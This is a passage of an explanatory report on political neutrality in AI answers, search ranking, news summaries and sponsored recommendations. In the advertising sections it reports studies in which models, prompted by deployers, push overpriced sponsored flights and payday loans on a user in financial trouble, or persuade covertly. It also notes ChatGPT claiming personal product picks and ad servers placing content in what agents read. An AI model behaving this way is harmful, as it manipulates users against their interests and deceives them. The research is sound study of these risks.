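In May 2026 the team published a large test of this definition, with a dataset called PARETO. They picked 20 issues on which Americans disagree mainly about values, such as abortion, deportation and school vouchers. For each issue they used one standard survey question to sort people into two sides. Sorting people separately on each issue was sensible, because most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, and views on the death penalty and labour unions had little to do with the usual left-right divide.

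The researchers then took ten questions per issue from Reddit posts and lightly edited them, for a total of 200 prompts. Two of the ten were neutral and the rest took a side, mildly or strongly. "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" is one of the mild ones. Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph of equal length and ended without a verdict.

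Each of 7,434 Americans rated four of the 1,600 answers without knowing which model had written them. They marked how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers converted "strongly disagree" to 0, "neither agree nor disagree" to 0.5 and "agree" to 0.75. A score of 0.68 means that people on average came close to agreeing that they approved, not that 68% of them approved.

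| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on the frontier | Share of issues where it was the neutral answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
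| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

Four of the five default answers pleased liberals more than conservatives, and GPT's had the widest gap. Grok's average gap was tiny because large gaps on individual issues offset each other. Its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Grok was also almost never on the frontier, because another answer nearly always pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

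The balanced answer did best by a wide margin. GPT wrote both that answer and the default answer that leaned furthest, so the improvement came from the instructions. Compared with GPT's default, the balanced answer raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by only 0.03. On each of the 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can evidently agree on what makes a good answer about it.

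People like answers that take their own side even more than balanced ones, so a vendor loses some approval by offering balance. On average the loss was under 10%, but it varied by issue. When the answer included both sides, conservative approval fell by 26% on abortion and liberal approval fell by 14% on cutting police budgets. The researchers attribute these drops to people who objected to any mention of the other side, such as one participant who wrote that there was "no place for school vouchers, period".

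In PARETO, answers to charged prompts received significantly less approval than answers to neutral ones, especially when the models gave their default answers. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its own test. However, PARETO's raters had not written the prompts, so some raters may have marked an answer down because the question annoyed them.

The results for single issues are less certain than the averages. Each kind of answer received about 186 ratings per issue, divided between two sides, so a gap of a few hundredths on one issue could be due to chance.

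### The Washington Post's test

A month later the *Washington Post* tested the models behind popular chatbots with questions from the perceived-slant study. A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). An answer counts as neutral on this test if it mentions both.

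OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Gemini presented both sides more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 57% of the time and gave only left-leaning arguments the other 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Grok produced more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still gave purely left-leaning ones more often. Arya, which the right-wing site Gab advertises as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

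The *Post* had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words, at the reading level of a 14- or 15-year-old. Thirty words is about two sentences, and few users ask for answers that short. Anthropic objected that Claude normally has more room for context, and OpenAI and Google said they could not reproduce the one-sided results.

A critic reran the test and found that the results depended heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments about 80% of the time under the *Post*'s instructions, 62% without the word limit and 34% without any of the instructions. Claude's figures under the same three conditions were 38%, 17% and 9%.

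Some of the questions were also odd. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Answering no counted as left-leaning, although most Republicans would presumably say no too. When the critic removed both the instructions and questions like this, the share of left-only answers fell to 16% for GPT-5.5 and to zero for Claude.

The *Post*'s result still has some value despite the word limit. Gemini mentioned both sides in 30 words, and a very short answer shows which argument a model gives when it has room for only one.

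An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one. When the critic rescored the longer answers for any sign of preference, 73% of GPT-5.5's still favoured the left to some degree, compared with 30% of Claude's. The *Post* therefore probably exaggerated how one-sided the models are in normal use, but it was right that they lean left.

### The Swedish test

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election on tasks that a voter might give them. The researchers combined 107 policy proposals, 97 from popular Swedish voting guides and ten of their own, with 77 writing tasks such as speeches, essays and social media posts. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, which made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all.

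Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated the texts on a scale from "only pro" to "only con". Given the neutral prompts, GPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 issues. Grok did so on nine, and on 50 issues most of its texts gave only arguments in favour. No model wrote mostly opposing text on any issue.

The "neutral" prompts help explain this. One was a request for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the euro", which is close to requesting a case in favour. A model may therefore score high for support because it goes along with the user's request, whatever its political lean. The five models other than Grok, taken together, wrote in favour of both introducing a third legal gender and repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although the two proposals have opposing aims. Grok wrote against the first and strongly in favour of the second, so its lean on this subject looks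 real. It was also more conservative than the others on migration and crime.

Bruinsma and colleagues then compared each model with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The Social Democrats came out closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A model could also look close to a party without favouring it. Parties scored −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal and a balanced text scored 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would look closest to whichever party held the mildest positions.

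Chalmers University of Technology's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), overstates the evidence. Failing to find a significant preference for a party does not establish that the models are in the middle. Human readers had also not finished the planned check of 540 texts when the paper appeared.

### Why the tests disagree

The *Post* found OpenAI's model the most one-sided of those it tested, while the Swedish researchers found OpenAI's the most balanced. Results for other companies also vary between tests.

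| Company | Perceived slant, 2025 | PARETO, default answers | *Washington Post* | Swedish texts, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left lean | Liberals approve more, by 0.12 | Only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Mostly balanced on 77 of 107 issues |
| Google | Close to neutral | Liberals approve more, by 0.07 | Both sides in over 90% | Mostly balanced on 43 |
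| xAI | Second-strongest left lean | Almost equal approval | Left-only more often than right-only | Mostly balanced on 9, and conservative on migration, crime and gender |

Part of the explanation is that the researchers tested different versions of each company's models and set them different tasks. A model has to leave things out of a 30-word reply to a yes-or-no question, but it has room for objections in a Swedish essay of several hundred words. Many of the Swedish prompts also asked for one side's arguments, so a model that wrote a balanced essay was arguably ignoring the request. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* describes standards in which senior experts set different rules for different kinds of prompt. Under those standards, Grok's one-sided essays could count as neutral and GPT's balanced ones as a failure.

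Finally, the tests give different marks to the same text. If a model sets out both sides of the death penalty debate and concludes that abolition is wiser, its answer would pass the *Post*'s test because it mentions both sides. American readers would probably see a left lean, supporters of the death penalty would approve of the answer less than opponents would, and a quiz would record only the conclusion.

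Balanced approval seems the best of these measures for a vendor that wants to know whether people on both sides will trust its default answers. It is the only one that penalises both refusals and slanted answers and also registers how readers react to each addition. But it faces at least three serious objections.

### Who counts as a side?

PARETO divides people into two sides, but many issues have more than two. On abortion, it groups someone who wants a ban with exceptions for rape with someone who wants no exceptions, and averages their approval. Measures of coverage have the same problem, because researchers must decide which views to include. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) observes, the result depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible.

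Stray's team suggests letting the population decide which positions an answer includes. If an answer has room for *k* positions and there are *n* people, any like-minded group of at least *n*/*k* people would have its position included. With 1,000 people and four positions, a group needs 250 members. The rule is based on the number of supporters, so a clever argument that nobody supports is left out. This is reasonable for a values question, but someone still has to choose *k*, and raising it from four to ten would lower the threshold to 100 people.

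Equal approval also gives a small side as much influence as a large one, which the team defends as a protection for minorities. Critics of formal equality reply that treating a powerful and a powerless group alike preserves the imbalance between them. The team answers that people often disagree about which side has the power, and that favouring either side would drive the other away.

The definition can also reward stubbornness, which is a harder problem. In the carbon tax example, suppose opponents decide to give a lower rating to any answer that includes the case for the tax, and their approval of the balanced answer falls from 0.66 to 0.50. The neutral answer would now be one that gives their case more space and scores 0.60 with supporters and 0.58 with opponents. The opponents would have moved the neutral point towards themselves by being less tolerant. The results on abortion suggest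 that this could happen without a deliberate plan. A vendor could reduce this effect by also testing whether an answer's arguments for each side are equally strong.

### Does approval reward flattery or error?

People like answers that agree with them. In PARETO, each side rated answers that argued its own case at about 0.75 and answers that argued the other side's case at less than 0.50. A vendor that maximised each user's approval separately would end up telling everyone what they wanted to hear. Balanced approval guards against this because both sides rate the same text, so an answer that flatters one side loses approval from the other.

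PARETO could still miss personalised flattery, because its raters read answers to strangers' questions in single exchanges. A chatbot that remembers a user's politics could flatter that user in a conversation that nobody with opposing views sees.

Error is the more serious worry, because a false claim that both sides believe, or that neither side notices, does not lower an answer's score. The raters' judgements of whether an answer was fair, unbiased and a good summary also rose and fell with their approval of it. Stray's team takes this as a sign that the statements measure one stable attitude, and similar studies of news support that reading. A vendor may therefore learn little more from a high fairness score than that people liked the answer.

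The team expects balanced approval to make models more accurate, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other. That is plausible where the sides know the subject well, but the study did not test it, and the team deliberately chose issues of value rather than fact. Until someone tests it, a vendor should check facts separately and use balanced approval only for contested questions.

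### Can American raters speak for other countries?

The perceived-slant, coverage and PARETO studies all used American raters. PARETO's raters were also younger than the public and mostly women, though demographics made little difference to approval.

A country's politics determines which questions are contested. One of PARETO's 20 issues is whether the government should make sure that everyone has health care coverage. The Swedish voting guides have no question that basic, but they include questions on whether central government should take over health care and whether the state should subsidise dental care in the same way. So an answer that gave equal space to the case against universal coverage might be neutral in Texas but seem bizarre in Stockholm.

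Models' apparent political leanings can also depend on which country's parties they are compared with. Bruinsma and colleagues found no significant preference for any party in Sweden, but they note that in a similar American study all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Some of that difference may come from comparing eight parties instead of two. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which applies Anthropic's paired-request method, found that models' political neutrality also shifts with the language of the prompt.

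The formula for balanced approval is not specific to America or to the left-right divide, so researchers elsewhere could use it with local issues and local raters. They would have to collect new ratings. A vendor would then have to decide which country's raters to follow when, for example, a Swede asks in English about American gun laws.

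## What does neutrality require of search and summaries?

When an AI system searches the web, its answer depends on the pages it finds as well as on the model that writes the text. Long before chatbots appeared, website owners, lawyers and regulators were arguing about how to choose such pages fairly. They used the term "search neutrality" for the demand that a search engine rank pages without favour.

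### The demand for neutral ranking

The campaign began with Foundem, a British price-comparison site. In June 2006 Google changed its search algorithm and Foundem fell from the top three results to the 70s, according to *Algorithmic neutrality*, by the philosopher Milo Phillips-Brown (2023). The site kept a top place on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, so a drop in its quality probably doesn't explain the fall. Its founders, Adam and Shivaun Raff, asked governments to intervene. Adam Raff wrote in 2009 that search results should be "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance", a definition that the law professor James Grimmelmann (2014) quotes in *Speech Engines*.

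*Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (Grimmelmann, 2010) examined eight meanings that campaigners had given "search neutrality" and rejected all of them. Grimmelmann's 2011 post of the same title gives some of the reasons. An engine that treated all websites equally would be useless, because people use search engines to separate the pages they want from the rest. A duty to return the most relevant results is too vague for a regulator to enforce. A duty to return only "good" results would let the regulator decide what people may see. A fully public algorithm would help spammers. The underlying objection is that ranking means guessing what very different users want, so regulators have no objective standard to judge it by.

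Phillips-Brown explains why relevance cannot supply that standard. Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". One page explains in depth how hurricanes form and describes an obscure storm, while another explains this briefly and describes Hurricane Katrina. If the first page scores 9 for depth and 3 for popularity, and the second scores 4 and 7, the first ranks higher by 6.0 to 5.5 when both qualities count equally. If popularity counts for 70%, the second ranks higher by 6.1 to 4.8. Relevance does not determine which weights the engine should use, so the choice has to depend on some other value.

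Knowing the searcher's purpose sometimes settles the weights, but a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no purpose that precise. Choosing at random doesn't settle them either, because it requires first deciding what to be neutral between. If a newspaper can interview only one of six candidates, two Democrats and four Republicans, a draw among the candidates gives Republicans a two-thirds chance, and a draw between the parties gives them an even chance.

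Phillips-Brown concludes that neutral search is impossible, and says the argument also applies to engines that answer questions directly. But he argues that the complaint against Google still holds, because values that complement relevance differ from values that override it. When relevance does not settle the order of results, an engine has to use some other value, but it does not have to rank its own page above a more relevant one.

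The Raffs were defending a similar position by 2012. In Open Rights Group's *Would the Real Search Neutrality Please Stand Up*, they accepted that many queries have no right answer and that no two engines will produce the same list. They objected only to arbitrary discrimination for financial gain. This is a much smaller demand than neutrality, and a regulator can investigate such discrimination without knowing the ideal ranking.

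Grimmelmann later proposed a different test, based on loyalty to the user. He compared a search engine to an adviser, who may hold any honest opinion about which websites are best but must not deceive the client. Google would break this duty if it showed people one website while knowing that most of them would have preferred another. The test permits a company to promote its own products when users want them. US regulators took a similar view in 2013, when they dropped the search-bias part of their Google investigation. They accepted that Google had added its own maps and flight results mainly to answer users' questions better.

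### The rule against self-preferencing

The European Commission was less forgiving, and in 2017 it fined Google about €2.4 billion for self-preferencing, which means ranking or recommending one's own products above rivals' for reasons other than merit. In 13 countries, Google had shown its own shopping comparisons in illustrated boxes at the top of the page, while rival services appeared as plain blue links that Google's algorithms could also push down.

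The EU's highest court upheld Google's fine in September 2024, but on fairly narrow grounds. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), a dominant company does not break competition law merely by treating its own products better than its competitors'. Google lost because of the characteristics of this market and how it had behaved there.

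The European Union's Digital Markets Act (2022) sets a stricter rule for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the European Commission designates. Article 6(5) forbids them to treat their own services "more favourably, in ranking and related indexing and crawling" than similar services from other companies. They must also apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million under this article for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominence than rivals' (European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026)). The Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from search, whether other companies offered similar ones, and whether Google treated its own better. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders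 on nine services*, it counted nine such services, including a solitaire game that appears when people search for one. It did not have to prove that anyone was harmed. The fine was about 0.13% of the annual turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, so the order to change the results page may matter more than the fine.

### How the rules apply to AI answers

The July decision does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The Commission said that Google had proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to both, and that talks would continue. *AI chatbots, Google's AI overviews are on the radar* (Hirst, 2026) reports that officials had also been considering whether to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act and create new duties for them.

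If an AI answer is a search result rather than a separate service, Google cannot be favouring a separate service by showing it. The Commission treats a feature as separate if it lets users do more than search, such as compare and filter hotel offers, or if it draws on a pool of sources chosen in advance. Google's sports panel is separate on the second ground because it relies mostly on licensed data. By that reasoning, an AI answer drawn from the open web looks like search, while one built mainly on articles licensed from publishers looks like a separate service. A German court interpreted "separate product" narrowly in a case about AI Overviews, but the question remains open.

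Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has dealt with AI answers more directly. Its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) obliges Google to rank unpaid results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including the results inside AI Overviews and AI Mode. The rule, which takes effect on 17 December 2026, also covers where Google places ordinary links relative to an AI Overview, so Google will need an objective reason for putting the Overview on top.

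Some companies asked the CMA to define "objective", but it declined because it thought the plain meaning was clear enough. Grimmelmann's criticism seems right here, since two objective measures, such as how often people click on a page and how many other sites link to it, can rank pages differently. The specific prohibitions are much easier to enforce. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has another commercial deal with it, or keeps its articles out of Google's AI features. Google must judge its own products by the same criteria as other companies', although a new feature can be exempt for up to six months.

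The rule does not cover advertisements. It refers to the ranking and presentation of results, so it is less clear what it requires of the sentences that Google's model writes. An AI Overview could, for example, link to every source in a fair order and still summarise only one of them.

Regulators have also considered the publishers whose work goes into these answers. In December 2025 the Commission opened a competition inquiry into whether Google pays them too little or sets unfair conditions for keeping their content out of AI summaries (Sinico, 2025, *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries*). In June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to give publishers effective control over how its AI uses their search content (CMA, 2026, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*). Google may not lower a publisher's ordinary search ranking for using that control.

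This is fairer to publishers, but it could make the answers worse. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions has a reason to withhold its reporting, while a campaign group that publishes to persuade people has a strong reason to leave its pages available. If enough newspapers withdraw, propaganda will make up a larger share of the model's sources and journalism a smaller one, even if Google is impartial in ranking what remains.

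### When a list becomes one answer

An ordinary results page still shows the source in fifth place, but an AI answer may leave it out altogether. The system retrieves some pages, uses some of what it retrieved, cites some of what it used, and combines claims that may conflict. It can be fair at one stage and unfair at the next, for instance by retrieving articles from both sides of a dispute and then repeating only one side's claims.

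Citations reveal only part of this, because a system may cite fewer pages than it reads. The user cannot tell whether the uncited pages were duplicates, irrelevant, or the only ones that disagreed. Since users rarely click on the sources cited in an AI Overview, few would notice if a cited page did not support the summary.

Summarising also changes the system's aim, which has to include truth as well as relevance. Phillips-Brown points out that a page arguing something is false is just as relevant as a page arguing it is true. In December 2016 the top Google result for "did the Holocaust happen?" was a neo-Nazi page that denied it. Google replied that a site's ranking reflects its relevance to the query and does not mean that Google endorses its views. That defence was weak for a search engine, and Google later removed the page. A system that writes "the Holocaust did not happen" in its own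 words can't use that defence. A summariser therefore has to judge its sources in a way that the Raffs never asked of a search engine.

### Three sources that disagree

Suppose a city has closed Mill Street to cars, and a resident asks an AI system whether the closure hurt the shops. The system finds three sources, all invented here:

- A university study of card payments found that sales fell by 2% compared with nearby streets.
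- In a survey by the shopkeepers' association, which opposes the closure, members estimated that their sales had fallen by 15%.
- A local news site reported the 15% figure from the survey.

The system could follow the majority, rely on the best source, or give each source equal space.

| Method | Summary | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | "Most sources say that sales fell by about 15%." | It counts one survey twice and drops the study |
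| Reliability | "Sales fell by about 2%." | The user never learns that shopkeepers report much larger losses |
| Equal space | One sentence on each source | The survey gets two-thirds of the text |

Averaging the figures would be worse than any of these. The system would report a fall of about 10.7% (the mean of 2, 15 and 15), which none of the sources found.

The system can fix part of the problem by tracing each claim to its origin. The news site added no evidence of its own, so there are only two independent sources, one for each figure. Neither figure has a majority, and equal space gives each half the text. Tracing claims matters on the web because dozens of sites may copy one press release, and a model that counts pages will count the copies as independent support.

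The system still has to judge reliability. The study is better evidence of how much sales fell, because it used payment records and compared Mill Street with similar streets. The shopkeepers were estimating, and they had a reason to exaggerate. But the study's card payment records leave out cash sales, which may matter for a market stall or a barber. If the resident had asked what traders think of the closure, the survey would be the better source. The system could not make these distinctions using a fixed list of trustworthy publishers.

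A good summary would begin with the study, then give the shopkeepers' estimate and its source, and add that the study did not count cash. This is close to Wikipedia's due weight, but it also shows the resident why the figures differ, which is worth the two extra sentences.

If the vendor in the same example led with the news site's version because it had a licensing deal with the site, it would be putting its commercial interest ahead of accuracy. A rule like the CMA's can forbid that, but it can't settle how much weight to give a survey of shopkeepers compared with a study of card payments.

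### How accurately do AI assistants report the news?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports one of the largest international tests of AI answers about the news, run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

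Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the AI answers they reviewed (EBU, 2025). The most common kind was missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, which affected 31% of answers. Another common kind was major inaccuracy, including invented details and outdated information, which affected 20%. When smaller faults were included, 81% of answers had at least one problem.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. The EBU and BBC found significant problems of some kind in 76% of its answers. They found significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with less than 25% for each of the other three assistants. If every assistant answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 35% for significant problems of any kind and 17% for sourcing. Those results are still poor, but the gap suggests that how a company attaches sources to its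 answers makes a large difference. The assistants also seem to have been improving. An earlier BBC study found significant problems in 51% of answers to questions about BBC news, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, gives the later figure as 37%.

The broadcasters were well placed to notice when an assistant misreported their work, but they also compete with AI assistants for an audience, which gave them a reason to mark strictly. Without a comparison group of summaries written by people, it is hard to know how much worse the assistants are than a journalist working quickly.

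Bad attribution is a problem for neutrality as well as accuracy. Some answers presented opinion or satire as fact. If an assistant presents a columnist's attack on a politician as something the BBC "reported", it gives one side's argument the authority of a news organisation. The broadcasters also list oversensitivity to the wording of a question as a fault, so two people whose politics lead them to word a question differently might read different accounts of the same event.

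A later audit had even worse headline results. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, judged by experts, to 3,136 prompts about news and everyday consumer questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that on elections, 90% of answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and nearly 36% contained a factual error.

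At least 54% of the election answers therefore contained no factual error and failed because an expert saw a partisan lean or objected to a source. An answer needed only one fault to count, so the 90% figure gives little indication of how serious the faults were. The factual errors are also uncertain, because Forum AI's specialists agreed much less about whether claims were true than about whether answers were neutral.

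Someone auditing a working product also cannot easily tell whether the model slanted an answer or faithfully summarised slanted pages. Researchers can tell in a controlled test because they choose what the model reads, as in the study of overgeneralisation in scientific summaries.

Researchers could use the same method to study political framing and omission. They could give a model two articles about a rent control law, one in favour and one against, and count which claims survive in the summary. They could then swap the order of the articles, or the newspaper names at the top, and repeat the test. If an article lost more of its claims when it carried a conservative newspaper's name, the text would be unchanged, so the slant would have to come from the model.

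### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, published an audit in *Politico* of how chatbots answer election questions. Of 168 answers from seven chatbots, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. About one answer in 13 (7.7%) mentioned no source in its wording except a partisan site.

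Alaska's Senate race shows why a site's name isn't enough. The Alaska Independent belongs to a group called American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator to One Nation, which is aligned with the Republicans. A voter couldn't learn this from either name. The Alaska Independent's name is also very similar to that of the Juneau Independent, an unconnected local news outlet that reported who was behind both sites.

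The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24 answers) to 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24), a gap that is probably too large to be due to chance. The gap between Perplexity (13 answers) and Gemini (10) could easily be due to chance. The prompts involved 12 partisan sites, six on each side, so the rate for ordinary election questions may well be lower than 48.2%. NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

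Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published far more during the period. A chatbot that treated every page alike would therefore have cited them more often, even with no political preference. Equal treatment again conflicts with equal effect, and here it favours whichever side can pay for more articles.

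A vendor would do better to look for the original reporting than to cite equal numbers of partisan sites from each side, because voters would gain little from more propaganda, even if it were balanced. When the vendor has to rely on a partisan site, it would do better to say who owns it, and it would have to apply that rule to both sides. For a local race that no independent newspaper covers, the vendor may have to tell voters that the only available accounts come from people who want a particular candidate to win.

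Ordinary search has similar weaknesses, so an AI answer is not necessarily worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which the US broadcaster and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or did not challenge a false premise in the question. A search engine failed only if every relevant link on the first page offered false information. The chatbots failed less often, even though the standard for search engines was generous.

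The AI answers nevertheless linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines did. The chatbots' advantage therefore probably came from how they handled their sources. Unlike a list of links, a chatbot can cite a state broadcaster and explain that its story is false. Counting citations would not distinguish that answer from one that repeated the story, so an auditor has to read what the system wrote about each source.

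## What does neutrality require when a system recommends a product, a vote or an action?

A summary can report two conflicting figures, but a recommendation has to put one option ahead of the rest. Suppose a student asks a chatbot which of three laptops to buy. One is the cheapest, one is the lightest, and the third is more expensive, heavier and slower than both. The chatbot can drop the third without taking a side, since no buyer has a reason to want it. Between the other two, the right choice depends on how much more the student would pay for a lighter laptop. The chatbot can't recommend one without favouring it over the other, and praising both equally wouldn't tell the student which to buy.

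People can still make demands about how the system chooses. It should use the student's criteria, and if the student gave none, it should ask for them or state what it assumed. No hidden interest, such as a commission from a manufacturer, should affect the result. The system should also explain its choice in terms the student can check, such as "the lightest one under €900".

An auditor can test for this by changing one thing at a time. The recommendation should change if the student's budget falls and another laptop now fits better, but not if a different manufacturer starts paying the vendor. This standard is close to the loyalty Grimmelmann wanted from search engines and to the duties licensed advisers owe their clients.

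### Adverts beside the answer

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026, to logged-in US adults on its Free and Go plans. By August it had extended them to Britain, Brazil, Japan and other countries. OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that adverts do not influence answers, and that it labels them and keeps them visually separate. It chooses adverts by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to adverts. During the test it kept them away from health, mental health and politics. The promise followed reports in December 2025 that OpenAI's models might prioritise sponsored content, according to PPC Land.

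Other companies have made different choices. Google has put adverts in AI Overviews on desktop since May 2025 (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026). Anthropic decided to keep adverts out of conversations with Claude and bought Super Bowl commercials to publicise the decision.

OpenAI reported in March that the adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers are independent of the adverts, because users would also keep trusting ChatGPT if they didn't notice the influence.

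*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. When asked which phone has the best camera, ChatGPT called the iPhone 17 Pro Max "my pick right now", while an AI Overview named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra. ChatGPT stated a preference in the first person in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, Gemini in 7% and AI Overviews in 2%. ChatGPT has never used a phone, so "my pick" gives its advice a personal authority it doesn't have.

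The recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question, so a single answer that favours an advertiser proves little. An auditor would have to ask many times, with and without the advertiser's money involved. The auditor would also have to use the real product, because ChatGPT's website and the version OpenAI sells to developers shared only 12% of their source websites on average when sent identical questions moments apart. The study does not test OpenAI's promise directly, because the researchers used logged-out sessions and OpenAI launched its adverts for logged-in users.

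European regulators may soon be able to find out more about ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that OpenAI must therefore accept independent audits and give researchers access to data.

### When the sponsor gets into the text

An experiment with 2,012 regular readers of e-books suggests that keeping adverts out of the answer matters more than labelling them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had each person choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

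| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

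The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. Placing sponsored books first in the chatbot made no significant difference compared with the search page. Persuasive text nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book, and labels did not significantly reduce that effect. If OpenAI keeps its promise, ChatGPT's adverts should work more like the sponsored placements than the persuasive text.

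The persuaded readers did not clearly end up worse off. When the researchers offered everyone $1 instead of the book, people in all five groups kept the book at similar rates. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5% of those who had talked to a persuading chatbot switched to the money. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were probably as good as the others. A real sponsor may pay to promote something worse or more expensive.

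Maier and colleagues tested that harder case by repeating Wu and colleagues' experiment. The system prompt made the model a booking assistant for a travel site with three sponsoring airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200–1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500–700. Ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials. At the midpoint of each price range, users who followed the advice would have overpaid by about $350 on average across all trials.

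When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1.0%. This fix takes little effort, but it helps only people who think to ask. The researchers also told the models to promote payday lenders, which make small, very expensive loans, and then had a user describe money troubles. The ten models promoted such loans in 958 of 1,000 replies, and two older OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs.

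Many of these models were small, and in both experiments the researchers had told the models about the sponsors. The results therefore show what a deployer can get a model to do, not what the big chatbots do unprompted. But OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers does not obviously bind a travel site that rents a model for its own assistant.

Neutrality matters more when the system is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out steps itself, such as searching, ordering and paying. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that place adverts in the material an agent's model reads while it works. The user may see only the purchase, so a label on the advert protects them only if the agent passes it on. Sellers may also learn which labels influence agents. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), Allouah and colleagues found that shopping agents respond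 differently to "sponsored" labels and to endorsements from the shopping platform.

An AI vendor that also sells phones or cloud storage has a conflict of interest even without advertisers. An auditor could give the vendor's agent two products with identical specifications and swap the makers' names. If the agent always picks the product with the vendor's name, it is self-preferencing. The same test with a famous and an unknown brand is harder to interpret, because a brand's record on repairs and refunds may be a good reason to prefer it.

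### Matching voters to parties

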